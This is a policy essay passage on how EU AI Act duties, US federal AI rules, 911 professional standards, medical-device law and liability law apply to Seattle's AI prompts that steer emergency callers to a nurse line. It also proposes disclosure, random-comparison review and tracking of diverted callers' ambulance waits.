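The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, would apply to Seattle's prompts if a European ambulance service used them. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including AI intended to classify or prioritize emergency calls, dispatch police, fire or medical services, or triage patients in emergency healthcare.

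A system can fall outside the category in two ways. First, the Act does not apply to software that only follows rules written by people, so it may not cover a program that lists the nearest free ambulances at all, even though such programs can do serious harm. Second, a listed system is exempt if it performs a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. Software that only transcribes a call might be exempt, but a message recommending the nurse line almost certainly would not be, because it is meant to influence the decision.

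The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, which here is the emergency service:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Manages risks throughout the system's life | Assesses the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use |
| Data | Uses relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing | Makes sure that the input data it controls suit the purpose |
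| Oversight | Designs the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assigns people with the training and authority to do so |
| Records | Writes technical documentation and builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
| After launch | Monitors performance and reports serious incidents | Monitors use and tells the provider about risks |

Deployers must also inform their workers before introducing the system, and tell people that it helps make decisions about them. Seattle's failure to tell callers would breach the second duty. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it.

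Article 14, on human oversight, mentions automation bias by name. Providers must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, especially when it makes recommendations. The drafting is unusually well informed, but awareness helps only modestly. In Skitka's experiments, teaching people about the problem reduced one kind of error but not the other. A service could satisfy the wording with a training slide, so the article's effect depends largely on whether regulators ask how many wrong recommendations its dispatchers catch.

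The Act doesn't guarantee an independent check either. For emergency dispatch, the provider assesses its own compliance, with no outside body involved.

These high-risk duties do not yet apply to dispatch. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year, part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then have longer to comply. If public authorities use them, providers and deployers have until August 2030, or less time if the design changes significantly. A European service that installs an AI dispatch tool this winter could therefore use it for more than three years before the high-risk rules apply to it, although data protection law applies immediately.

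### United States rules and professional standards

The United States has no equivalent law for city 911 centres. The main federal rule on high-impact AI is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and it lists safety-critical functions of emergency services among the uses presumed to be high-impact. A system can qualify even if a person makes the final decision, so Seattle's standard defence would not exempt the prompts from the memorandum.

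Agencies must test such a system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train its operators and give affected people a way to seek review. They had until April 2026 to do this or stop using the system, unless a senior official granted a waiver. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it would apply to a dispatch centre in a national park but not to the 911 centre in the next town.

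The federal government offers local centres advice on AI, and they face no penalty for not following it. CISA recommends that centres write an AI implementation plan, inventory their data and consider a comprehensive risk assessment. It also points out that an outside company may be processing the data.

Two professional bodies, the National Emergency Number Association (NENA) and APCO, publish voluntary standards on matters such as training, call answering and data exchange. NENA, for example, calls for centres to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds. The standards become binding when a state law or contract adopts them, and a court may treat them as evidence of what a competent centre would do.

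Their joint standard on quality assurance recommends reviewing at least 2% of calls, which is sensible for checking call-takers but weak for checking software. If a centre takes 100,000 medical calls a year and its software makes a dangerous recommendation on one in 2,000, a random 2% sample would contain, on average, only one of the 50 affected calls, and reviewers could easily take it for an isolated error. A centre that uses AI prompts should review a much larger share of the calls that involve them.

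That leaves most binding rules to states and cities, and Seattle shows how a local rule can fail. The city had a surveillance ordinance and a published AI policy, and in autumn 2025 its council asked the Seattle Information Technology Department for a series of reports on AI. The prompts were live for most of that period. If a rule relies on a department to refer its own software for review, any software the department does not refer will go unreviewed. A safer rule would bar the city from paying for any AI used on emergency calls until the review is public.

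Staff can also challenge a deployment in court. Moss (2026) reports in *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls* that a union representing workers at the Onondaga County 911 centre in New York has sued to stop the county from using AI to answer certain non-emergency calls. The suit does not concern AI that ranks emergencies or sends ambulances, and it is not evidence that the county's software has harmed anyone. Whether an employer may automate that work is a separate question from whether the software recognises an emergency reported on the non-emergency line.

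### When medical-device law applies

Medical-device law can apply to dispatch software in both the EU and the United States, depending mainly on what the manufacturer intends the software to do. A program that ranks ambulances by travel time is normally not covered, because it does not diagnose or treat anyone. A program that alerts a call-taker to a probable cardiac arrest is much more likely to count as a medical device. The nurse-line prompts fall between these cases, because a manufacturer could describe them as applying the fire department's protocol or as judging how ill the caller is.

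In the EU, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs approval from an outside body. This matters because the AI Act alone would let the provider of a dispatch system assess itself.

US medical device law exempts some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. In 2022 guidance, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration argued that people making time-critical decisions may not be able to do this. A dispatcher who sees an unexplained message during a call is a good example. A manufacturer that relies on the exemption would struggle to show that its users review the basis for the recommendations. It is also unclear whether every 911 dispatcher counts as a health professional.

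### Who answers for a harmful recommendation

Suppose a dispatcher transfers a caller after a software prompt, and the caller dies waiting. The vendor can say its software only advised, the dispatcher can say she followed the department's protocol and software, and the department can say a trained dispatcher made the decision. Each reply is partly true, and together they could leave the family with nobody to hold responsible.

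The family would first have to prove that the prompt made a difference, which in an American civil case usually means showing that it more likely than not did. The 32% rise would not be enough. If diversions rose from 100 to 132 a week and the prompts caused the whole increase, 32 of the 132 callers, or 24%, would otherwise have had the ordinary response. Knowing which calls had a prompt would help. If 66 of the 132 did, and all 32 extra diversions were among them, the chance for each of those 66 callers would be 48%, still just short. The recording might provide the missing proof, for instance if the dispatcher was arranging an ambulance when the message appeared. But a family would have to know that the software existed before they could ask for the log. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that a wrongly diverted caller "has a right to know how it happened".

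Dispatchers are poor targets for negligence claims. Many states protect them from liability for ordinary negligence, and this is reasonable because they have only seconds to act. They also do not choose the recommendation software, its threshold or the number of calls they have to handle. Holding them responsible would mostly encourage dispatchers to do whatever is easiest to defend afterwards.

Vendors are better placed to prevent defects, but the outcome of suing one for bad advice is uncertain in the United States because courts have not settled when software counts as a product. European law will soon be clearer under a revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.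 Courts may presume the defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Agencies control most of the conditions that make a wrong recommendation harmful. Seattle's fire department decided which calls the prompts cover, where diverted callers go and what happens to them next. It seems right that the agency should be liable to the patient first, and then recover the money from the vendor if the software was defective. In a case that did not involve AI, Seattle paid $1.86 million to the family of William Yurek, who died of a heart attack in 2021 after medics waited outside for the police because of an outdated caution note on his address (Fortune, 2023). According to the lawsuit, the note concerned a previous tenant. The family did not need to show who had failed to delete it.

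Hiring a contractor does not necessarily remove the agency's responsibility. In the Hogan case, the judge found that the city had owed her a duty of care and declined to rule out the city's responsibility for AMR's actions. The case never reached a jury, which would have had to decide a difficult question of causation. Hogan's phone showed outgoing calls about two days after she called 911, there was no autopsy, and the medical examiner gave the cause of death as probable heart disease.

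A city that relies on lawsuits to expose unsafe software may learn nothing from the ones that settle. In summer 2026 the estate dropped its claim against the city and, within hours, settled confidentially with AMR, which also paid for the city's defence. Beekman, in *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman’s 10-hour ambulance wait*, points out that Washington's public records law would have required the city to disclose a settlement of its own.

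### Disclosure, review and the cost of delay

The argument against a long review is that, if a tool really frees ambulances, each month of delay leaves someone without one. This deserves a serious answer, particularly from people who would never have to decide who gets an ambulance.

As a rough calculation, suppose the prompts divert 32 extra callers a week, each of whom would have occupied an ambulance for an hour, in a city with 20 ambulances on duty (apart from the 32%, these figures are invented). The city gains 32 ambulance-hours out of 3,360, or about 1%. If 2% of those callers needed an ambulance urgently, the prompts would delay help to about 33 people a year. The 1% gain could outweigh those delays in a city where patients often wait for a free ambulance, but it would be worth much less in one where they rarely do. Seattle's argument from capacity may be correct, but it remains a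 guess until the city tracks what happens to diverted callers.

A department can disclose its use of recommendation software on its website without delaying calls. The page could name the software, describe what it recommends and report each year how often dispatchers followed it and how those patients fared. As Calo notes, callers could not use this information to choose a different emergency number, but reporters, councillors and families could use it to ask questions. I would not recommend a recorded notice at the start of each 911 call, because it would delay every caller by a few seconds, including those whose relatives are not breathing.

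Independent review takes longer, but in Seattle the data-sharing agreement dates from 2019 and the first live prompt from the end of 2023. In that time, the department could have run the software silently and had outsiders examine the results without delaying the launch. Urgency is a better excuse in a sudden epidemic or flood, when a service might reasonably accept a short review first and a full one afterwards.

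Suspending the prompts now, as some experts want, is harder to judge. It would protect callers from wrong prompts, but dispatchers would still divert people to the same nurse line on their own judgement, with the same unlimited waits. It would also end the chance to compare calls with and without prompts. I would prefer the city to show the prompts on a random half of eligible calls for a few months, announce this publicly, and let the university publish the results without approval from the department or Corti. If the city won't do that, suspension is the better choice, because continuing would expose callers to an unknown risk without anyone learning from it.

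Either course requires the city to record how long diverted callers wait for an ambulance and what condition they are in when it arrives. Councilmember Bob Kettle, who chairs the public safety committee, wants the city to track those waits and consider a time limit. Some other cities with nurse lines already do both. In Seattle, AMR would have to agree, because it signed a new five-year contract in 2025. When asked in September whether the company would agree, Scoggins said, "We haven't asked that question."
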